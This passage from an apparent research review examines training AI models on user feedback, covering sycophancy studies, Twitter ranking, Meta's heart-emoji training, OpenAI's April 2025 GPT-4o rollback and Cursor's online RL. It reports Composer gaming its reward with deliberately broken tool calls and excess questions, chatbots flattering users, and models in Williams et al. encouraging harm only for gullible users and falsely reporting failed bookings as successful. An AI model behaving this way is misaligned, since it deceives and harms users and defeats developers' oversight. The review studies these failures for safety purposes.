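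Specific requests were more useful for that. The researchers searched participants' written comments and found that 7% had asked for shorter answers at least once and 24% for longer ones. People who had asked for brevity in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the researchers counted only earlier conversations. Taken at face value, the estimate implies that someone who asked for brevity in all their other conversations would give length no weight, though hardly anybody asked that often. The search also missed about four in five such requests, because many people ask indirectly.

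Knowing all this about a person barely helped to predict their choices. A model that treated everybody alike put pairs of responses in the right order 65.8% of the time. Adding the sliders did not detectably improve this, and adding demographic information made the predictions worse. The largest gain from personal information was 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct pair in 770. Switching to a stronger model that also used no personal information gained 1.11 points.

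Chen and colleagues found stable differences between participants, especially over length, but most people had only about six conversations. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated the person's tastes from each half, the two estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Simulations with real differences built in gave similarly low correlations, so this result doesn't show that people all want the same thing. A company with hundreds of conversations per user might estimate individual tastes much better.

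### Written instructions and past choices

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) asked whether people convey their preferences to an AI better by describing them or by showing it past choices. In the study, 267 American adults chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They then made 13 similar choices themselves, which served as the test. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, saw only a person's first 13 choices, and another saw only the instructions. Participants could win money from the agents' choices as well as their own, so they had a reason to take both tasks seriously.

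The agent with the past choices matched 74% of the later choices, and the agent with the instructions matched 71%. An agent with neither matched 65%, because some lotteries are better than others for almost anyone. The past choices added nine percentage points to that baseline, and the instructions added six. Two past choices worked as well as the instructions, provided those choices weren't easy.

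People's own instructions did worse because they left things out. Ellis and Huang had Claude describe each person's preferences from their first 13 choices, and an agent that followed these descriptions matched 73% of choices. People's instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546.

Instructions did worst for people whose choices broke the usual rules of rational choice. For example, someone might prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. The second pair only divides both chances by four, so expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, requires the same preference both times. For people who showed no reversals of this kind, instructions and choices worked about equally well. Each additional reversal lowered the match rate by 2.6 points for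 choices and 4.1 for instructions, since it is hard to write down a rule that your own choices don't follow.

People also couldn't tell which method suited them better. Each participant chose one of the two agents to act for them. Excluding ties, 56% chose the one that later matched them better, which is not significantly different from chance. Most had chosen the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their predictions were poor.

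"Revealed" again means something narrower than behaviour, because the participants chose between lotteries at a researcher's request. The test also favours past choices, since it scores both agents by later choices of the same kind. If someone writes "always take the higher average payment" and then avoids a gamble with the higher average, the test counts the mismatch against the instructions, although that person might want an agent that follows them. Slovic's preference reversals suggest that past choices would often predict later choices better than any other kind of answer. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preference may be unclear when their words and choices differ, for example because of impatience or the wish to look good.

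The AI model can also affect which evidence an agent follows. When Ellis and Huang gave an agent both the choices and the instructions, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 49%.

### How much agreement do people want?

When asked in general terms, people say they want honesty and information from AI. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which respondents mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 228 people described a personal problem and rated the kinds of support they would value from either an AI or someone close to them. They valued understanding and validation much less from an AI than from a friend or relative, but valued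 practical advice about equally from either.

People's judgements of actual conversations can be quite different from their stated wishes. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. People rated the supportive version's responses 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The percentages were the same in the other experiment, where people read about an imaginary conflict and a single AI response. In both, the supportive version left people surer that they were in the right and less willing to make amends.

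In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people had a short conversation about a personal problem with each of three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o: a sycophantic one that affirmed their views, a neutral one and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic version. The published test statistic implies that the others got about 25% and 20%. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, extended to three options, these shares correspond to a reward gap of log(54.6 / 25), or about 0.8, between the sycophantic version and the second most popular. People who chose the sycophantic version tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

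Other experiments found that people did not prefer extra sycophancy. In Naveed and Fain's study, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no special instructions, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and an "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. On five-point scales, people rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the default for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. But the sycophantic versions scored no better than the default.

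Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people liked a chatbot less when it was made more sycophantic. The 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to give to a stranger or how to invest some money. Before some of the decisions, they talked to a chatbot that either resembled an ordinary consumer product or had extra instructions to make them feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards. They found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less inclined to keep it for a later conversation, a choice that had a small chance of taking effect, but this difference was only marginally significant.

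The experiments differ in what they compared and in what people were doing.

| Experiment | More agreeable version | Less agreeable version | Task | Which did people prefer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | About as supportive as commercial chatbots | Told to treat the user's actions as unjustified | Personal conflicts | More agreeable |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Told to affirm the user | Affirming language removed, or told to challenge | Personal advice | More agreeable |
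| Naveed and Fain | No special instructions | Told to put accuracy before agreement | Policy discussions | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Told to agree and validate | No special instructions | Policy discussions | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Told to build confidence in the user's leaning | Like an ordinary chatbot | Economic and social decisions | Less agreeable |

In these comparisons, people preferred the more agreeable chatbot only when the alternative agreed less than an ordinary chatbot does; against an ordinary chatbot, it did no better or slightly worse. Ordinary chatbots already agree with users a good deal. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 62% of the ordinary version's arguments supported the user's initial leaning, which was typical of 54 other models they tested. Extra instructions increased this to 77%. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current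 models may already supply about as much validation as users like.

If that is right, a label about sycophancy depends on which two answers the developer compared. A reward model would learn to favour agreement from pairs of an ordinary answer and a blunt one, and to penalise it from pairs of an ordinary answer and a gushing one. A model trained only on the first kind of pair could reward more flattery than anybody wanted.

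The task could also explain the difference. Someone describing a quarrel with a sister may want support, whereas someone deciding how to invest wants to know what they have overlooked. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment reduced people's errors on questions with a correct answer and moved their decisions away from their initial leanings. The more sycophantic one barely moved their decisions. But the experiments differed in both the comparison and the task, so we can't tell from the results which mattered more. To find out, researchers could test the same three levels of agreement on both personal conflicts and financial decisions.

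They would also need to keep the tone constant. People who disliked the version that treated their actions as morally unacceptable may have objected to the scolding rather than the disagreement, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their prompts changed warmth and agreement together. They also measured accuracy separately from approval. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer on a test of truthfulness, the objective version finished with 82% of its answers correct, compared with 60% for the default and 9% for the most sycophantic version. The participants never saw those questions, so the experiment doesn't show that they would knowingly prefer a wrong answer.

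Most of these measures are ratings or choices that a researcher asked for, but the experiments also give some hints about behaviour. In Naveed and Fain's study, people who disliked the objective version exchanged about as many messages with it as others did with the friendlier versions, although the study required a certain number of exchanges. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study that asked 1,364 people to have 12 conversations with one version of a chatbot, or none if they were in the control group. People felt more understood by the sycophantic version and rated it as more helpful than the neutral one. About 16% of those assigned to a chatbot dropped out, with no significant difference between the versions, but a bonus for finishing may have kept people from quitting the version they liked less.

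### What people engage with and what they say they value

Social media offers better evidence about unprompted behaviour, because its ranking algorithms learn from what users do. In 2023, Twitter (now X) chose which tweets to show by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The company's randomised experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with a chronological feed.

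In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether people said they wanted the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users through a crowdworking site. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown, using a browser extension, and the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order. For each one, they described the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones.

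| Outcome | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

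People valued the algorithm's choices very slightly more overall, but valued its political tweets somewhat less than those in the chronological feed. If the answers followed bell curves, people would value a political tweet from the algorithm more than a chronological one about 45% of the time. The difference in anger was larger, and the algorithm's tweet would be the angrier of the two about 63% of the time.

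Following an account is also a choice, and the chronological feed already reflects it. If the algorithm had only shown people more of what they chose to follow, its tweets should not have been so much angrier. It could still have been picking out angry tweets that people secretly wanted, so the researchers also asked about each tweet. However, Milli and colleagues did not record what these 806 people clicked. The study's evidence about behaviour comes from the algorithm and Twitter's earlier experiments, so it compares what the algorithm had learned from engagement with what readers said about the tweets it selected.

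Somebody may reply to a tweet because it infuriates them, so engagement can easily differ from approval. But survey answers may also be biased, because readers may not want to admit to a researcher, or to themselves, that they enjoy insults aimed at the other party. The study shows that engagement and survey answers differ for political tweets, but it can't show which is closer to what people want.

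Ranking tweets by what people said they wanted to see removed much of the anger but made the feed more one-sided. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers took each person's 20 or so tweets and kept the ten that the person most wanted to see. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but they were less partisan mainly because fewer came from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

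By contrast, earlier research on Facebook, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found that ranking by stated preferences reduced how much people saw from their own group, defined by race or religion. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side deliberately and not just out of habit, in which case asking them to reflect would not remove the bias. Many tweets tied because people could answer only yes, no or indifferent, and the researchers found that breaking the ties against hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without making the feed more one-sided.

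Each person had only about 20 tweets to choose from, and the algorithm had picked half of them. Readers might welcome polite tweets from opponents if there were any to choose. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The algorithm also has some influence on the chronological feed, because people tend to follow accounts it has shown them.

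### Three signals from a robot in a shopping mall

Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, trained the same robot on a rating and on two kinds of behaviour. The small humanoid robot spent 12 days in a Japanese shopping mall, where it gave directions and chatted with passers-by in more than 1,400 encounters. It could speak slowly, normally or fast, and either concisely or in detail, which made six styles. In separate runs, it learned from one of three signals: a rating of 6 or 7 out of 7 on a tablet, a goodbye or thank-you at the end, or a conversation of at least two turns. Visitors gave the rating on request, while three researchers watched the camera feed and decided by majority vote whether each behaviour had occurred.

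The robot learned by Thompson sampling, a method for balancing the use of what has worked against trying something else. It keeps a range of plausible success rates for each style, draws one value at random from each range, and uses the style with the highest draw. Starting from no information, a style with s successes and f failures has an estimated success rate of

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

and the range narrows as encounters accumulate. The robot began each run by trying every style about five times.

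The robot's main speaking style differed between runs. With ratings as the signal, it spoke at normal speed in 70% of encounters. With goodbyes, speaking concisely at normal speed did best, but only narrowly. With conversation length, the robot mostly spoke slowly and concisely or fast and in detail. Song and colleagues conclude that no style is best overall and that an operator should choose the signal that matches their goal.

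They also ran the robot with randomly chosen styles, and those results complicate the conclusion. The table gives each style's success rate in the learning run for that signal, then in the random run.

| Speaking style | Good rating | Goodbye or thanks | Two or more turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 41% / 42% | 33% / 27% | 60% / 41% |
| Slow, detailed | 49% / 40% | 0% / 29% | 25% / 51% |
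| Normal, concise | 63% / 63% | 39% / 24% | 56% / 47% |
| Normal, detailed | 61% / 57% | 36% / 43% | 50% / 65% |
| Fast, concise | 38% / 74% | 39% / 50% | 44% / 67% |
| Fast, detailed | 56% / 72% | 0% / 47% | 60% / 76% |

In the random run, the two fast styles did best on all three signals. Each style has the same number of encounters for every signal, which suggests that the researchers scored the same 450 encounters in all three ways. If so, the ratings and behaviour were largely consistent about which styles worked. The main exception was the normal, concise style, which came third for ratings and last for goodbyes.

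Song and colleagues left the random run out of their main comparison because they collected it mainly on holidays, when the mall's visitors behave differently. That is a fair reason, but the learning runs also had different visitors, since they took place on different days or floors. Early luck may have affected the results too. In the run that rewarded goodbyes, the slow, detailed style and the fast, detailed style each failed their first five trials, so the formula estimated each one's success rate at 1/7, or 14%. The robot then used the two styles only seven more times in total. Eight failures in a row would be very unlikely for a style that succeeds 47% of the time, as the fast, detailed one did in the random run, so the weekday visitors probably did differ. But eight trials are too few to show much about how well that style would have done with them.

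The behavioural signals are also ambiguous. A second turn might mean that the visitor was enjoying the conversation, or that a short answer had left out something they needed, such as directions to the toilets. To tell whether visitors' ratings and behaviour really conflict, researchers would need to score every encounter by all three signals, on weekdays as well as holidays, and ask some of the visitors why they kept talking.

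## What happens when a deployed model is trained on its users' reactions?

The robot in the shopping mall could change only how fast and how fully it spoke. A chatbot trained on its users' reactions can change anything it writes, so it may learn ways of earning good reactions that never appeared in the old logs. Even if good answers got more thumbs-up than bad ones in those logs, the developer saw that pattern only in the old model's answers. Once training rewards thumbs-up, the model gives different answers, and those that earn the most may not be good. Some manipulate the user, for example through flattery, and others exploit how the company's software records and scores what happened.

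### Hearts before and after training

Engineers at Meta measured a signal both before and after they trained on it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how they built a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a response with a heart emoji, which about 0.1% of responses received. The predictions looked excellent at first. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to earn hearts, the average predicted score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the heart rate in live tests.

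The engineers then trained three versions, varying only how much weight they gave to hearts alongside helpfulness and safety. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users. The helpfulness scores came from a reward model trained on annotators' preferences.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
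| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose, so the reward model was still predicting them correctly, but they had become a worse measure of helpfulness. Users had often given a heart as they left, and responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. With the largest weight, the chatbot repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

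The extra goodbyes were easy to spot but probably did little to increase heart reactions. Per million responses, hearts rose from about 1,000 to 1,280, and responses with "bye" rose from 7,200 to 28,000. If a goodbye doubles the chance of a heart, the extra goodbyes would have added only about 20 hearts. Most of the gain presumably came from the more cheerful tone, which is less clearly a fault.

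In *CharacterFlywheel*, another team at Meta (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) reports similar problems with thumbs-up reactions to the company's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions by recognising the use without judging the response. The team concluded that reward models built from these signals were unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning.

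Training can also increase flattery when honest replies score higher on average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's highest-scoring answers. Suppose that half of a model's flattering replies score 1 and the other half −1, while every honest reply scores 0.1. Honest replies have the higher average, but training favours the highest scores more as the penalty β for drifting from the starting model gets weaker. If the model starts by flattering half the time, training with a very strong penalty (β = 10) makes honest replies slightly more common than flattering ones. With β = 0.1, more than 99.9% of replies are flattering. A trial that used only a strong penalty would therefore miss the problem.

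### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several reward signals score each response during reinforcement learning, and their relative weights shape the model's behavior. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

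OpenAI did not publish the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a flattering reply earns 0.3 less total reward than an honest one, the starting model writes each half the time, and β is 0.1. The trained model would flatter about 5% of the time. If the thumbs signal adds 0.2 to the flattering reply's reward, that rises to 27%. If some other change adds 0.15 instead, it rises to 18%. Either change alone leaves the honest reply more common, but with both, the flattering reply earns 0.05 more than the honest one and the model gives it 62% of the time.

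OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it required before release measured sycophancy. The company then ran an A/B test, which compares versions of a model by giving them to different people, with a small number of users. These tests track thumbs ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns, and the results were favourable. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of those impressions alone, and it chose to release it.

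*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, describes the same decision based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Several candidate versions had reached the A/B test, and one known internally as HH won. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users.

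The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about the flattery. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Users knew they were judging when they gave thumbs ratings, while their return visits were implicit signals. Both favoured the update, so the episode gives no reason to trust one over the other. Their agreement was also only weakly reassuring, because a model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well in a test that counts them.

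It is less clear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and named several changes that may have contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis, that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither account describes a comparison between models trained with and without the new signal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. Those updates included the March version that OpenAI had just restored, and the signal added in April can't explain that version's sycophancy.

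In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help, but the rate at which users return daily already measures more than their reaction to a single answer, and HH had done well on it.

### What Cursor learned from its users' edits

A charming tone is less likely to influence programmers' reactions to a coding model, because they have to work with the code afterwards. Cursor, which makes a coding tool of the same name, used these reactions to train two models. The earlier one, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. The company's problem was that too many unwanted suggestions distract people.

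Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion increases the expected reward only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises this reward shows nothing when it estimates p to be lower. The developer can set a different threshold by changing the rewards. For example, rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 would set it at 50%.

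After training on users' reactions, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all the suggestions that disappeared were ones they would have rejected. The model had learned when a particular person would rather not be interrupted, which is difficult to learn from annotators.

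Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company collects interactions with the current version, turns them into rewards and updates the model. It checks the new version on coding tests before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours, so users may get several versions in a day. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

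These gains are small, and the post doesn't give the underlying rates or the number of users. Latency also fell by 10.3%, and people may complain less when they wait less. Still, a programmer has more reason to remove a bad edit than a chatbot user has to remove a heart reaction.

Both exploits Cursor describes let the model avoid a penalty, much as Tab does when it stays silent. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the agent had called a tool incorrectly. Discarding an example doesn't push the model either way, so it amounts to a reward of zero. Composer therefore learned to make broken calls on tasks where it would probably fail and lose reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

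The other exploit was harder to recognise because the behaviour is often welcome. Part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, and Composer wasn't penalised for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't penalise asking too often, and without a change the rate of editing would have collapsed. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise it, though the post doesn't explain how.

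At Meta, the logging discouraged clarifying questions. Nie and colleagues found that users often skipped the thumbs-up after an early question and gave it to the final answer, so a model that predicted thumbs-up scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. In both products, this pressure came from when the software recorded a reaction and what it counted, not from users' opinions about being asked.

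Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are riskier with live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulated test, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done, so each exploit acts as a bug report. This works only if the company collects the evidence. Cursor missed Composer's broken calls because its own software discarded the evidence, but it caught the excess of questions because they changed an average it was already monitoring.

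### When only a few users are vulnerable

An exploit that works on only a few users would barely change such an average. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn one in training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. After each round they trained it on the ratings with KTO, the method that learns from single responses marked good or bad, then collected ratings of the new version, as a company might after each release.

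In one setting, users described a harmful desire, such as taking drugs or stealing, and rated supportive replies highly. In another, the model tried to book a ticket, but the tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Other users were unsure whether to try something harmful, or asked political questions that revealed their opinions. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging the harmful desires and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. It also left out the risks of harmful choices and agreed strongly with extreme political views.

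This shows that training can quickly produce such behaviour where feedback favours it, even though the starting model almost never did most of these things. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward the behaviour, so the results don't measure how often real people would.

The researchers then made only some of the users gullible in the conversations about personal problems. Even when as few as 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage harm in their conversations while giving everyone else suitable advice. In the main experiment, the background text hinted that these users were gullible, but other cues gave the same result.

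A model can learn to encourage harm even if only a small minority of users reward it for doing so. Suppose that encouraging harm raises the reward by 1 with the 2% of users who are vulnerable and lowers it by 1 with everybody else. A model that encouraged harm with all users would lose 0.96 per conversation on average. A model that can identify the vulnerable users and encourages harm only with them gains 1 in each of those conversations and loses nothing in the rest. This raises the average rating by 0.02, so an A/B test would show a slight improvement.

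Reading a sample of conversations might not reveal the problem either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a chatbot behaved badly only with a group that size, a reviewer who read conversations from 1,000 random users would have about a 50% chance of seeing none of them.

Standard precautions helped less than the researchers expected. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round reduced the harm in some settings, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying and instead talked users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. On public tests for sycophancy and toxicity,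 the trained models often scored about the same as the original. Those trained with safety data looked better than those trained without it, although they still encouraged harm.

The same harmful behaviours emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The closest evidence from real people is a study by Wen and colleagues, which found that RLHF can teach a model to persuade human evaluators that its wrong answers are right. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the targeting result, and testing it on real users would be hard to justify ethically.

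Paid annotators can be fooled too, but Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it. The model can learn tricks that work on annotators in general but can't tailor them to one person. A deployed chatbot often has its whole conversation with the user, and sometimes a memory of earlier ones.

### Why people keep using what they do not value

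Flattery may explain a good rating, but people also returned to HH more often. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) offer a mathematical model of why people might keep using something that is bad for them. They had social media in mind, but they open with a party. A host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips may refill it, although the guest would rather have it out of reach. Refilling a bowl of salad would be fine, but the host can't tell the two cases apart just from seeing the bowl emptied.

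In the model, a person looks at one item after another. With probability p, an item appeals to an impulsive part of the mind, and the person continues to the next one without thinking. Otherwise a reflective part decides whether to stay. While still interested, the reflective part gets an average value v from each item and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item, its interest continues with probability q.

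The interested phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that the person gets nothing more from the platform but stays until an item fails to trigger the impulse, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of these wastes W. So

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective part decides whether to visit, and stays away if the expected value is negative. In the table, v is 1.5 and W is 1.

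| Change to the content | q | p | Session length | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More compulsive | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| Much more compulsive | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| As compulsive as users will tolerate | 0.9 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| Slightly more compulsive still | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0 (no visits) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.933 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

A company that sees sessions grow from 10 items to 15 can't tell from that figure whether users are getting 50% more value or none at all. If it kept making the content more compulsive, engagement would rise steadily until people suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only compulsiveness changes, the level that maximises session length always leaves users with zero value.

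More compulsive content may also be more enjoyable, for example if v = 1.5 + 0.4p. The user's value then peaks at 6, when p is 0.5 and sessions last 11 items, while session length peaks at 18.6 items, where the value is zero. A developer who increased session length would at first make users better off, and an early A/B test would confirm it. Beyond 11 items, longer sessions would make users worse off. The problem doesn't depend on greed, because the company in this model wants its users to be happy.

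The model assumes that the reflective part's preferences are the person's real ones, which someone who enjoys being idle might dispute. It also assumes that people judge correctly whether a visit will be worthwhile. If they do, return visits are better evidence of value than long sessions because they reflect a considered choice, and HH's higher return rate would be a good sign. But people can return to a chatbot out of habit or loneliness, and a short test may end before they notice that it isn't helping them.

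Rewarding return visits doesn't remove the incentive to please, either. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. They trained a model on real conversations to predict many user behaviours, including whether someone would return within days, and used it to pick the best of several candidate replies in simulated conversations. By a separate model's estimate, picking replies for predicted return alone raised retention less than half as much as picking them for a mix of 26 signals. A single reply has little visible effect on whether somebody comes back days later.

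Picking only replies that users would agree with achieved 95% of the gain from the mix. The simulated users then wrote shorter messages and showed fewer signs of distress, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as people disclosing less rather than feeling better. Rewarding the model for long user messages didn't help, because it led users to dwell on their problems.

Heavier training caused further problems. Reinforcement learning on the 26-signal mix lengthened Ash's replies from 116 words to 253 without adding much content, and simulated users disengaged more, although the reward penalised disengagement. With another training method, replies collapsed into a repeated filler word, yet estimated retention still rose.

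### The case for learning from real users

The filler word also supports using live data, since real people probably wouldn't have come back for it. Jackson and colleagues argue more generally that a company can simulate a programmer's computer quite faithfully but not the programmer. Simulated users, like those of Williams and colleagues, react only as their designers or training data lead them to. Annotators are real people, but they judge somebody else's task and seldom find out whether the answer worked.

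Live data also stays up to date. Nie and colleagues' reward model from September 2024 predicted annotators' choices correctly 72.5% of the time on data from its own period, but only 56% to 58% on three later batches. In an A/B test, a model trained on prompts from recent conversations produced 10.6% more engagement among people who used the characters than a model trained from the same starting point on prompts from earlier versions. A reward model built from stored conversations, however carefully labelled, would probably lose accuracy in the same way.

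Live tests can also expose a reward model's mistakes. Meta's V12 beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time according to a reward model built from user traffic, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but in a live test it reduced engagement per active user by 2.9%. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement, but their main reward came from annotators, so they don't show that training directly on users' reactions works. Zhu and colleagues provide more direct evidence from Ash. They trained a version offline on preferences derived from their mix of predicted behaviours, and in a live test it increased users' long-term retention and signs of progress such as new insights.

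OpenAI's automated tests and A/B test missed the GPT-4o problem, but users' public complaints made it obvious within about two days. The A/B test had counted clicks, choices and visits. Expert testers had also described their doubts in words, but OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers.

Signals from finished work may be more reliable than reactions to single answers. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will be judging complete results. But users can keep an edit because it is good or because they never read it, and the second becomes more likely as agents write more code than people have time to check.

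## How can careful judgements and behavioural logs be combined?

A log doesn't show how many programmers kept an edit without reading it, but a developer could have an engineer check a few hundred kept edits chosen at random. Careful judgements are expensive and log entries cost almost nothing, so it helps to know how many judgements would be as useful as a large log.

### A million log entries against a hundred judgements

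Suppose a developer wants to know what share of users prefer answer A to answer B, and the true share is close to one half. Statisticians often score an estimate by its mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

With n unbiased judgements, the variance of the estimated share is 0.5 × 0.5 / n, or 0.25/n. A log with a million entries has a variance of only 0.00000025, but if users' habits or the position of a button shift its share by 5 percentage points, its mean squared error is about 0.05² = 0.0025. Ten million more entries would barely reduce this error, because almost all of it comes from the bias. One hundred unbiased judgements have the same error (0.25/100 = 0.0025), and 500 have a fifth of it (0.0005).

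A very large log with bias b is therefore worth 0.25/b² judgements, or 2,500 if the bias is 1 percentage point and only 25 if it is 10. The developer can't measure b from the log alone and needs judgements on some of the same cases, which can also be used to correct the log.

### Correcting a log with a small sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, worked out how to do this for scientists who have many machine predictions and few careful measurements. Their method for averages is close to one that survey statisticians already used. For the share who prefer A, it gives

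corrected share = average signal over the log − average of (signal − judgement) over the small sample

If the signal favours A in 56% of all log entries, and in the sample it favours A in 55% of cases while the judges favour A in 50%, the corrected share is 56 − 5 = 51%. The developer doesn't need to know why the signal leans towards A. The variance is

variance of the gap / n + variance of the signal / N

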